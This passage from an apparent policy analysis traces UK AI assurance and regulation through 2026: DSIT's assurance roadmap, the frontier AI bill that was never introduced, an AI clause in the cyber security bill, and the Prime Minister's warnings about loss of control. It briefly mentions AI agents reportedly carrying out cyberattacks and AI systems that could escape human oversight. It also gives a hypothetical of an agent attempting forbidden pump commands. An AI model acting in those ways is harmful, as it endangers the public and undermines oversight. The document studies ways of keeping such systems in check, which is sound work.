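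The information barrier matters a great deal for proofs. DSIT listed what an assurance firm might need to see, including the requirements that set the limits of a system's use, the algorithm and the model's parameters. Someone checking a formal guarantee would need the requirements because the specification comes from them, and would usually need the parameters because a proof about a neural network is specific to their values. One solution DSIT mentioned was a secure environment in which an auditor can examine a model without taking it away, which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined had piloted. Eight months later, Ammann suggested zero-knowledge proofs to deal with the same reluctance to share information.

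### Certifying people, processes or firms

DSIT considered three ways of raising quality and chose to start with people.

| Route | What it would tell a customer | DSIT's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | The assessor has the right skills and follows professional rules | Start here. Demand was increasing, and the work could begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework |
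| Certify processes | The firm's method, such as a bias audit, follows a recognised standard | Later. The standards were new and little used, and certification could suggest agreement that did not exist |
| Accredit firms | The firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Later. Services varied too much for general requirements, and few standards were available |

The reasoning is fairly convincing. It makes little sense to certify a method before experts agree on it, and a certificate is hard to update when practice changes. Certification can also be slow. DSIT noted that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average. DSIT thought it was too early even for a regulated profession, and proposed voluntary steps towards one.

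Some accreditation went ahead anyway. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the organisations that issue certificates, was already running a pilot on certifying how companies manage their AI. In January 2026 it accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) for AI certification. The trade body BMTA reported this as the world's first such accreditation.

The second route, a British standard for the process of verifying AI, would have been the most useful for formal verification because it could have given assessors criteria for judging a proof, as DO-333 did in aviation. DSIT did not reject this option, but it started with people and postponed the question of which methods count.

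### Why the roadmap left out product certification

After listing the three routes, DSIT wrote that certification of AI products "is beyond the scope of this work". This limited what the policy could do for provable safety, because a formal guarantee is a claim about a product, and the three routes certify only the assessor, the audit method or the audit firm. In the earlier grid example, the claim is that a particular controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance per hour of letting the frequency leave its band, given a stated world model.

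Assurance firms could still give opinions on products. BSI, for instance, already sold a service that checked a system's algorithms, models and data. The roadmap addressed whether customers could trust such opinions, and it did not create an official mark for AI systems. DSIT said its approach would complement product certification "should a regime emerge", but did not say that the government intended to create one.

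A better assurance profession could nevertheless help with proofs. CDEI borrowed a five-part structure for assurance from accountancy, and it fits the grid controller fairly well:

1. **Three parties.** The controller's manufacturer is responsible for it, an independent firm assesses it, and the grid operator relies on the assessment.
2. **A subject.** The firm assesses one fixed version of the controller.
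3. **Criteria.** These are the permitted frequency band and the limit on the probability of leaving it.
4. **Evidence.** The manufacturer supplies the proof, the world model and the data behind the model.
5. **A conclusion.** The firm reports whether the controller meets the criteria, and under which assumptions.

Since a proof checker can handle the mathematics, the firm would spend most of its time on the specification and the world model. It would need to check, for example, whether the estimates of power-station failures are up to date, and whether the model includes a network fault that disconnects two plants at once, as happened in 2019. A trained, independent person is well placed to make those judgements. The roadmap's first choice could therefore strengthen the part of a guarantee that a proof can't cover.

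Using formal verification in third-party assurance depends on assessors learning to do it. In 2021 CDEI expected data scientists to provide formal verification. The research on auditors' skills that DSIT summarised in 2025 emphasised social impact, risk, ethics and regulation, with deeper technical knowledge for some roles. It did not mention formal specifications or proofs.

### Whether the omission was deliberate

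DSIT's roadmap mentions neither formal verification nor ARIA, which puts it at level 5 of the scale. It uses the word "verification" several times, but only to mean independent checking of any kind.

This could simply be because DSIT was writing about how to improve an industry, and its earlier guide to techniques was still available. Few assurance firms were probably selling proofs about AI systems, so formal verification may have seemed irrelevant to the market.

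That explanation works less well for the passages on innovation. DSIT called for new ways of assuring highly capable AI and said that Britain had few forums for collaborative research on assurance. It discussed AISI, a £500,000 competition on bias and a pilot scheme in Singapore, but not ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which would have been natural to include. Officials may have thought ARIA's research was too far from commercial use, or may not have considered it assurance. Either reason would be consistent with DSIT having no plan to turn ARIA's results into a standard.

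The ministers' statements were about growth. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, wrote in the foreword to DSIT's roadmap that assurance had "a vital role to play in building confidence in AI systems" and that she hoped to make the UK "the most attractive home for businesses seeking to adopt AI". The written statement to the Commons, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), made the same case, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave the statement in the Lords. Neither the foreword nor the statement discusses what kinds of evidence developers should have to supply.

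In July 2024, the month Labour took office, the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) urged the government to draw up a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards. The think tank also wanted Britain to capture a large share of the global market, so it saw no conflict between compulsory standards and growth. If DSIT had taken that advice, someone would have had to decide what evidence was sufficient and whether a proof could replace a test. Under a voluntary policy, officials could leave those decisions to each company and its customers.

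### The Innovation Fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund was the part of the roadmap most likely to help formal methods. DSIT wanted it to pay for "innovative and novel AI assurance mechanisms" for the risks of highly capable AI, and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026. DSIT told Parliament that the fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. A tool for proving limits on an AI controller in a factory might have qualified.

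By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Assurance Innovation Fund had opened a call, set selection criteria or made competitive awards. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies updated in July, describes the fund as active but lists no recipients. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, includes a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". So there is no evidence that formal methods won or lost a competition for this money.

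The government did commit a similar sum to the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. According to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), NPL will receive £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded the contract directly, on the grounds that for technical reasons there was no competition.

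It is unclear whether this money came out of the £11 million. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) described it as a central pillar. If the contract used the fund's money, only about £500,000 would be left for everyone else. But the government's review in January listed the centre and the fund separately, and techUK was still expecting applications in September. With VAT, the contract is worth £12.6 million, more than the whole fund.

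The centre's stated purpose is to improve testing. DSIT asked it to speed up the creation of "new testing and evaluation tools", research good practice and help industry validate new products. The contract sets targets for research papers and other outputs, joint projects and events, but none requires a regulator to adopt anything the centre produces. The centre costs about £2.6 million a year on average, roughly what ARIA gives one of its smaller cybersecurity teams for a whole project.

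Narayan, the AI minister, told NPL that trusted tools for assessing AI were "essential for businesses to deploy them with confidence" and expected the centre to speed up adoption. Clark had made the same argument for the roadmap.

Measurement and proof could still complement each other. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, promises methods for defining what is measured and for quantifying uncertainty. A world model needs well-measured inputs, such as how often equipment fails and how quickly a battery responds. If NPL can quantify the uncertainty in those inputs, an engineer can prove a limit that holds across the range of plausible values. The programme doesn't mention this use and lists no speakers from ARIA.

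The work of Christopher Burr, a speaker from the Alan Turing Institute, most closely matched ARIA's original aims. According to NPL, his group studies how to build AI for critical infrastructure from "bounded, measurable parts", and how to keep claims about the AI demonstrably true while it runs. The group's first test case is air traffic control. It is unclear from NPL's description whether the group uses formal proof.

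### The consortium and the call for a second stage

DSIT's plan for an AI assurance profession depended on a consortium chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Narayan presented it as a way to help people "seize the benefits AI offers", according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

Its first-year tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assessors need and map the information they need from clients. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), these should lead to a professional certification scheme, probably starting with AI auditors. All three tasks were still in progress at the end of September, when techUK noted that the sector had no agreed skills framework and no professional body. In December 2021, CDEI hoped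 for a "thriving and effective" assurance industry within five years.

techUK insisted that assurance "is not a compliance exercise", and attributed rising demand to investors, insurers and buyers. These groups could make proof a normal expectation without a law. An insurer covering a rare but very expensive failure, for example, might charge less for a system with a proved limit on its probability. But that would be a commercial standard, and each insurer or buyer could set its own terms.

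In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praised the roadmap's ambition in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but argued that AISI should take a central role in the assurance market. AISI would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. The government could then choose its suppliers from a known list. They acknowledged that this would take AISI beyond its current remit and require a political decision.

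This would be stricter than the voluntary system, since a firm that failed to meet the requirements could lose public contracts. It would still certify assessors rather than AI products, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri described the requirements in terms of how well a firm evaluates models. AISI could decide that some systems in a power station need a formal proof, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri did not propose this.

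They also suggested that AISI and ARIA develop a joint research agenda, which would give ARIA the link to assurance policy that the roadmap lacked. One possible subject was "AI verification", which differs from formal verification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, which uses the term for tools that make claims about the development and deployment of AI provable. For instance, a customer could check that a company is running the model it claims to run. That would help a regulator confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its tests, but it would not show that the model is safe.

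## The frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced, 2024 to May 2026

Labour's promised law on the most powerful AI models would have been the obvious place for ministers to require formal guarantees. The government never published a draft, so the evidence about its contents comes from ministers' statements and from what unnamed Labour sources told reporters. Both describe a short bill that relied on testing, with no mention of mathematical proof or a numerical limit on risk.

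### The Conservative case for waiting

Rishi Sunak argued against legislating early. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of it. But he also asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Instead of a law, he announced the AI Safety Institute, so that companies would no longer be the only ones testing their models.

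A supporter of formal guarantees could have used this argument to favour proof over testing, because a tester has to know what to look for, whereas a proof that covers every input doesn't depend on first finding out everything a model can do. Sunak did not discuss this possibility, and described the institute's work as examining, evaluating and testing.

The government had moved some way towards legislation by February 2024, when it replied to a consultation on its AI white paper. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It would consider a law only if it judged that:

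- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risk;
- it could not rely on all the companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- compulsory measures would significantly reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

A duty to prove a chatbot safe would not have met the last of these conditions, but a duty limited to containment software might have.

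The government proposed numerical thresholds, but only to decide which models the law would cover. They would combine the amount of computing used to train a model with its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Similarly, the EU's AI Act originally singled out models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Ritchie and colleagues explain. A company can use such a threshold to work out whether the law applies to it, but not how low it must keep the chance of a disaster.

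The February 2024 paper also listed ten groups of questions for future policy. They covered obligations, enforcement, the open release of models and when it might be necessary to pause development. None of the questions was about what evidence would be enough to show that a model is safe.

The government came closest to discussing guarantees when it said that the institute's evaluations would not designate any AI system as "safe", because it was "not clear that available techniques could justify such a definitive determination". This is probably the best evidence that officials thought guarantees were not ready, since "available techniques" could include formal verification. But the passage is about the limits of the institute's tests and does not mention proof.

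The same department did mention proof that month, in a guide to AI assurance that advised organisations to consider formal verification. The February paper summarised nine safety processes for frontier developers, including evaluations, security controls and ways to report vulnerabilities, but none involved proof. So officials knew of the technique but did not recommend it for frontier models.

They also expected existing regulators to deal with most narrow AI systems, such as electricity grid controllers. This was sensible, but it meant any new law would apply to general-purpose models, which were the hardest to prove safe.

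The government promised an update on developers' new responsibilities by the end of 2024. The Conservatives lost office in July, before it was due.

### What ministers said the bill would do

Peter Kyle had set out a fairly demanding plan in February 2024, when he was Labour's technology spokesman in opposition. According to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, companies would have to tell the government when they planned to develop systems above a certain capability level. They would also have to run safety tests under independent oversight and share the results.

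Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was more tentative. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. It did not name a bill, and Deniston and colleagues found nothing in the accompanying notes about what the requirements would be.

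Kyle, by then technology secretary, gave more detail that November. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* excerpts a Financial Times report in which he said that Britain's voluntary agreement on AI testing was working, and that the bill would make such agreements with leading developers legally binding. The bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. Computing reported that he had separately assured technology firms that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone adds their own proposals.

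A minister told the House of Lords on 21 November that the law would build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the minister's explanation that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it. Ministers gave the same reason for much of their other safety policy.

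Kyle gave his fullest account to MPs on 3 December, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He said twice that he was not "disrupting" or seeking to disrupt the existing level of regulation. "I am not changing the voluntary code itself," he said, later correcting "the voluntary code" to the commitments that companies had made at the summits. He said the institute would get long-term objectives set in statute, so that no minister could interfere with it. Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, took his evidence to mean that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing.

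This was less than Kyle had proposed in opposition. He did not repeat the idea that companies should notify the government before developing a very capable system, and a promise to leave the commitments unchanged made it hard to add anything new.

### What the leaks added

It was unclear from public statements whether a company could refuse to let the institute test a model. Kyle had spoken of making testing agreements binding. But according to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government told the committee in January 2025 that putting the institute on a statutory footing would strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers.

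The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) gives the clearest account of a testing duty. Citing three Labour sources briefed on the plans, it reported that the bill would have required companies to hand over large models, such as ChatGPT, for testing by the institute. The newspaper repeated this in June. The duty would be consistent with the Bletchley commitments, in which leading companies pledged to give the institute priority access to their systems.

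One of the sources said ministers had no firm proposals yet for what the law would contain, while another said officials had prepared a version months earlier. Both could be true if officials had written a draft that ministers no longer intended to use.

### Where a guarantee might have fitted

The Guardian described the bill as the government's answer to fears that AI could become advanced enough to endanger humanity. Kyle shared some of this concern, warning at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" (City AM, *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*). This purpose made the bill a more natural place for formal guarantees than the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

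The Seoul commitments came closest to providing an opening. Ritchie and colleagues describe them as promises by major developers to adopt safety frameworks that keep the risks from their frontier systems to tolerable levels. A company could in principle express a tolerable level as a probability. But if the bill had copied the commitments unchanged, companies would probably have remained free to decide what was tolerable and how to show they had achieved it.

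A strict numerical limit would be hard to support with tests alone. Suppose a company decides that one successful misuse of its model a year is tolerable. Its testers make 1,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions, and all of them fail. By the 3/n rule used earlier for the grid controller, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per attempt. If users make 100,000 attempts in a year, as many as 300 might succeed. To support the company's limit, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, and the result would apply only if users behaved like the testers.

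Kyle seemed more confident in testing than his department had been. He told the committee that the institute's work made sure that "all the issues you can imagine are taken care of before deployment". Ten months earlier, the department had written that evaluations could not establish that a system was safe. Kyle may only have been speaking loosely, but he did not suggest in his answer that testing should be supplemented with stronger methods.

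Kyle did talk about proof later in the same session, when he said that everything on the committee's table, including the bottles and pens, "has to be proven safe before it is released", but that online products did not. This is an argument for making companies show that their products are safe, which supporters of guaranteed-safe AI also want. However, he was answering a question about social media algorithms. Manufacturers don't prove mathematically that pens are safe, so he meant that they have to satisfy safety rules before they sell their products.

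In the same session, Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked Kyle how the institute, ARIA and the Regulatory Innovation Office would interact when they evaluated new technologies. The office exists to speed up regulators' approvals. Kyle replied that the organisations "will not interact", and explained that the institute needed independence to concentrate on safety before deployment. He described ARIA as the part of his department that takes the most risk, set up to make "high-risk investments".

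As a prediction, this was wrong, because within eight months ARIA was helping to fund the institute's Alignment Project. Kyle may have meant only that the three would have separate responsibilities. But if he had expected the bill to use ARIA's research on guarantees, he would have had good reason to describe a connection between ARIA and the institute, whose future role in the law he had just explained. That he described none is the strongest sign that he was not thinking of Safeguarded AI as preparation for legislation.

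### The delays and the reasons for them

Ministers first hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, the Guardian's sources said. In public, Kyle had promised legislation within the next year. In its January reply to the committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult "shortly", according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* from SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

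By late February 2025, the sources did not expect the bill before the summer. They blamed Donald Trump's return to the White House. Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government had just sided with Washington at the Paris AI summit by declining to sign a declaration that 66 other countries had endorsed.

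A government spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course" to make sure its approach was "future-proofed". Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told MPs that month that there was "no bill at the moment".

In June, the Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) reported that Kyle now wanted to replace the short bill with a longer one covering both safety and copyright, which would take at least another year. The government was in a standoff with the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. A government source said that ministers could use the AI bill "to find a solution on copyright". This was more or less the kind of wide-ranging bill Kyle had promised to avoid, and frontier safety legislation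 now had to wait for the copyright dispute.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. In November a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any AI bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Kendall gave evidence to the Commons committee on 3 December. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) said she had "all but" confirmed early that month that there would be no bill. Drawing on Politico's reporting, it said ministers hoped to tackle AI harms through online safety law instead.

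Kendall's public concern was with chatbots. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* that she told the committee chatbots might need new legislation, because Parliament had written the Online Safety Act before they became common. Such a law could have covered some of the same companies as a frontier AI bill, but its purpose would have been to protect users, particularly children, from harmful conversations. It would also have faced the problem of specifying what counts as harmful advice.

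Two weeks later an MP asked about AI regulation, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that AI was "already regulated in the UK". In the answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he cited data protection, competition and equality law, and promised action where existing laws were not enough. In February 2024 the government had said that those laws were weakest for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. Narayan did not say whether that had changed.

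Lord Holmes, a peer campaigning for an AI law, noted in February 2026 that ministers had published neither draft legislation nor a consultation. He said they had indicated that they might still legislate on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

### The King's Speech of May 2026

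The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. AI did appear in the plans for the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out products in regulatory sandboxes. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes the sandboxes as open to AI products in several sectors.

A sandbox produces the same kind of evidence as any other trial. If the grid controller ran in one for six months, or about 4,380 hours, without a breach, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the hourly chance of a breach at about one in 1,460, far above one in a million. A regulator might sensibly ask for a proof before allowing such a trial on the real grid, but SCL's account of the proposal does not mention a proof.

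Ministers also carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session. It would place new security duties on many companies that provide IT services to government, businesses and essential infrastructure. A week after the speech, ARIA invited bids to build verified security software, which these companies might one day use to help meet those duties. ARIA's new work therefore fitted the cyber bill better than the missing AI bill, though there is no sign that ministers made that connection.

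### Why the plans left out guarantees

None of the reasons for delaying the bill concerned the state of safety research. Ministers may have judged formal guarantees unready for legislation, and the scientific advice and the department's doubts in 2024 about declaring any system safe would have supported that judgment. But if they had been waiting for better methods, they could have said so when they postponed the bill, and that would have been a more comfortable explanation than fear of losing American investment.

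There is also little evidence that anyone in the department was assessing whether ARIA's methods were ready for use in law. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee alongside Kendall in December 2025. He said the department checked whether ARIA was achieving what it set out to do, but was not trying to "second-guess" its investments (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). He was discussing funding, so his answer does not rule out a separate assessment by the officials working on the bill.

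The other explanation, which fits the record better, is that the bill never got as far as technical standards. Vallance said there was no bill, one Labour source said there were no firm proposals, and the promised consultation never appeared. However, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as drafting a bill, and officials may have discussed evidence standards in private.

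Even a finished bill might not have contained such standards, because British laws often leave technical detail until later. One example, which the 2024 paper mentions, is the law on the security of internet-connected consumer products, which Parliament passed in 2022. Ministers set out the security requirements in regulations the following year. An AI law written the same way could have omitted any mention of proof and still allowed ministers or a regulator to accept it later.

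But Kyle made a decision about substance before the delays began when he promised not to raise the existing level of regulation. Requiring a proof would have broken that promise at any stage of drafting, but accepting one as a way for a company to show that it had kept its commitments would not have. That second option would have put the law at level 2 of the five-level scale, alongside DO-333 in aviation. The bill ministers described was at level 5, with no mention of formal guarantees, and nobody is known to have asked them whether a proof would count.

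## The Burnham government's search for powers over frontier AI, autumn 2026

Burnham's ministers looked for powers in a cyber security bill already before Parliament and sought an international agreement, rather than reviving the missing frontier AI bill. Pressure to act had grown quickly. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described increasing reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

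The first sign of new powers came on 4 September, when Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Under such a power, the government would have to decide that a model was dangerous before it could act, whereas a requirement for safety guarantees would make the developer show that the model was safe.

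### From an open letter of options to a promise to legislate

Burnham addressed the United Nations on 22 September. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a letter about AI regulation from Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Taken literally, that includes a duty to supply formal proof, but Narayan named no specific intervention.

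He was more sceptical at Labour's party conference. According to Breese, he said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, but training itself is not banned. Limits on training in Britain also do not address the immediate problem, since the agents in the reported attacks came from companies abroad.

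On 12 October Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". He compared the task with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

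The comparison explains why he put so much weight on AISI, but a factory inspector had a rule to check, such as a limit on children's working hours. AISI had more than 100 technical specialists but no legal standard for them to apply to a frontier model. Narayan said the institute would help to shape a shared understanding of technical standards, and it published its first view that afternoon.

His written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), was more concrete. He wrote that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. It had been working with the AI companies and the American government, including at the UN General Assembly, to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before their release. The institute was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. Ministers had to negotiate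 for this access, whereas a legal right to test the models would not have depended on the companies' goodwill.

In a paragraph of the statement headed "Verification", Narayan said that reducing the risks of AI systems may increasingly depend on independent verification of "important claims about their development and operation", and promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help. This is the closest that any minister came that autumn to the vocabulary of provable safety, but it concerns AI verification of the kind discussed earlier, which can confirm which model a company is running but not that the model is safe. For example, a tamper-resistant chip might sign a record of the model in use, and a regulator could compare that record with the fingerprint of the model that AISI tested.

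Such hardware could also support a formal guarantee by showing that the system in use is the one the proof covers. Narayan did not make this connection, and his statement mentions neither formal verification nor ARIA.

### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

DSIT had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to protect essential services such as health, energy and water (DSIT, 2025). The bill extends cyber security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Those companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines.

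In the October statement, Narayan wrote that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations, and understanding incidents properly so that others could learn from them. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the aim was to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow.

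In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, one critic, Smith (2026), read the same clause much more broadly, arguing that it would give the government power over AI companies anywhere in the world.

| | The government's purpose | Smith's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Essential services and the companies they depend on | Also the developer of any model that such a company uses, including a foreign developer |
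| What the state could do | Find out how AI incidents happen and stop them recurring | Inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models |
| What brings the powers into play | Incidents, near misses and risks to essential services | A regulated company's use of the model could be enough to bring its developer into scope |
| What follows | Regulations, after consultation | Sanctions for companies that don't comply |

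The two readings can be reconciled, because ministers could want the power only for investigating incidents and still end up with one that reaches further. On Smith's reading, it could reach foreign developers through the bill's category of "critical suppliers", roughly the companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. If an energy company relies on an American model, the model's developer might become one of these suppliers. This is only a possibility, and Smith, who opposed the clause, had reason to stress its breadth. A regulator would presumably have to show that the supplier was critical, which would be hard if a power station used the developer's chatbot only to draft letters.

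The government's clause dealt more with finding out what had gone wrong than with stopping an AI system in an emergency. It was narrower than an amendment to the same bill from Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, which would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly called this a "kill switch". The official explanation in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* describes the powers as a last resort. Sobel's amendment also called for reports on emergencies to consider AI systems that could "escape human oversight".

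Smith expected Monday 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to scrutinise the government's clause. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Burnham's office promised to pass it and to table a further amendment on whether the rules should cover government services. Even once the bill passed, the AI powers would depend largely on regulations ministers had yet to write.

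### Whether the clause could be used to demand a proof

Nobody in government proposed using the clause to obtain formal guarantees. Whether the clause would allow this depends on what a regulator asks for, as an example from the water industry shows.

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to control its pumps. Every command passes through a small gateway program, which forwards only those on an approved list. The regulator wants to know whether the agent could ever send the pumps an unapproved command.

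On Smith's reading, the government could order a test. If the company ran the system for 10,000 hours and no unapproved command got through, the 3/n rule used earlier would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 per hour, or about 2.6 failures over a year of continuous operation. A proof that the gateway never forwards an unlisted command would be much stronger, because it would cover whatever the agent tried to send. Engineers can now produce such proofs about ordinary software, as the October results for 123 libraries showed.

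So the regulator would have good reason to want the proof. But a power to require "testing" probably doesn't cover demanding one. In ordinary English, testing a system means trying it out, and a company that had done so thoroughly could say it had obeyed the order. Ministers would have a stronger legal basis if they wrote the requirement into the regulations, for instance by listing a machine-checked proof as one acceptable way to show that a gateway is secure. That would bring the policy to level 2 on the five-level scale.

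Requiring a proof from everyone would be harder. Under the 2018 regulations that the bill updates, operators of essential services must take appropriate and proportionate security measures. If the new AI rules follow that model, a regulator could defend requiring a proof about a small gateway that protects a city's water, but could hardly defend requiring proof that a general-purpose model never behaves dangerously, since no company could supply one. British courts also expect ministers to use a power for the purpose Parliament gave it, so a law about essential services would be a poor basis for demanding guarantees about matters such as a chatbot's medical advice.

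The near-miss reports that Narayan suggested might do more for formal guarantees than the power to order tests. If the gateway blocked 200 unapproved commands during those 10,000 hours and none caused harm, an ordinary accident record would be empty. Near-miss reports would show that the agent attempts something forbidden about twice every 100 hours, with a margin of error of about 14 per cent if the attempts are independent. The regulator could then judge how heavily the water company depends on the gateway, and therefore whether a proof about it is worthwhile. The reports would also give engineers data for the world model that a guarantee about physical harm would need.

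Even with a proof about the gateway, the agent might cause a flood by sending only approved commands in a bad order. Ruling that out would take a specification of safe sequences and a model of the pipes, which is the harder problem that ARIA's original programme was meant to solve.

The clause is at level 5, and there is no sign that ministers had formal proof in mind. It still matters more to provable safety than the previous two years' growth plans and assurance policies, because it would create a legal power to which a rule about proof could later be added.

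### The warnings of 29 and 30 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks from AI. At Burnham's request, the government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

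"Proof" here almost certainly means convincing evidence, not a mathematical guarantee. Still, the warning points to a weakness of testing that a guarantee might fix, which is that next year's model may behave differently from the one tested this year. A theorem about a training method, like the one about debate, could in principle cover both models, provided its assumptions still held for the stronger one.

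The warning also reached a higher level of government than earlier ones. In February 2024, officials wrote in a policy paper that available techniques might not justify calling any AI system safe. This time, the institute's directors took their doubts about safety methods directly to the prime minister, who repeated the main concern in public.

Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He also sent it a letter (Burnham, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026). The hearing came days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI had assisted. He warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He also said that the technology could tip into one "that creates significant harm" (Barker, *What can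 Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for countries to agree on one core principle, "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted to turn it into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would rest on four guardrails:

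- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. He offered the companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be "transparent and responsible", but announced no new legal duty on frontier developers. The Budget had provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, more than eight times what ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI over four years. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention ARIA's programme or formal verification.

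### What "humans must remain in control" would require

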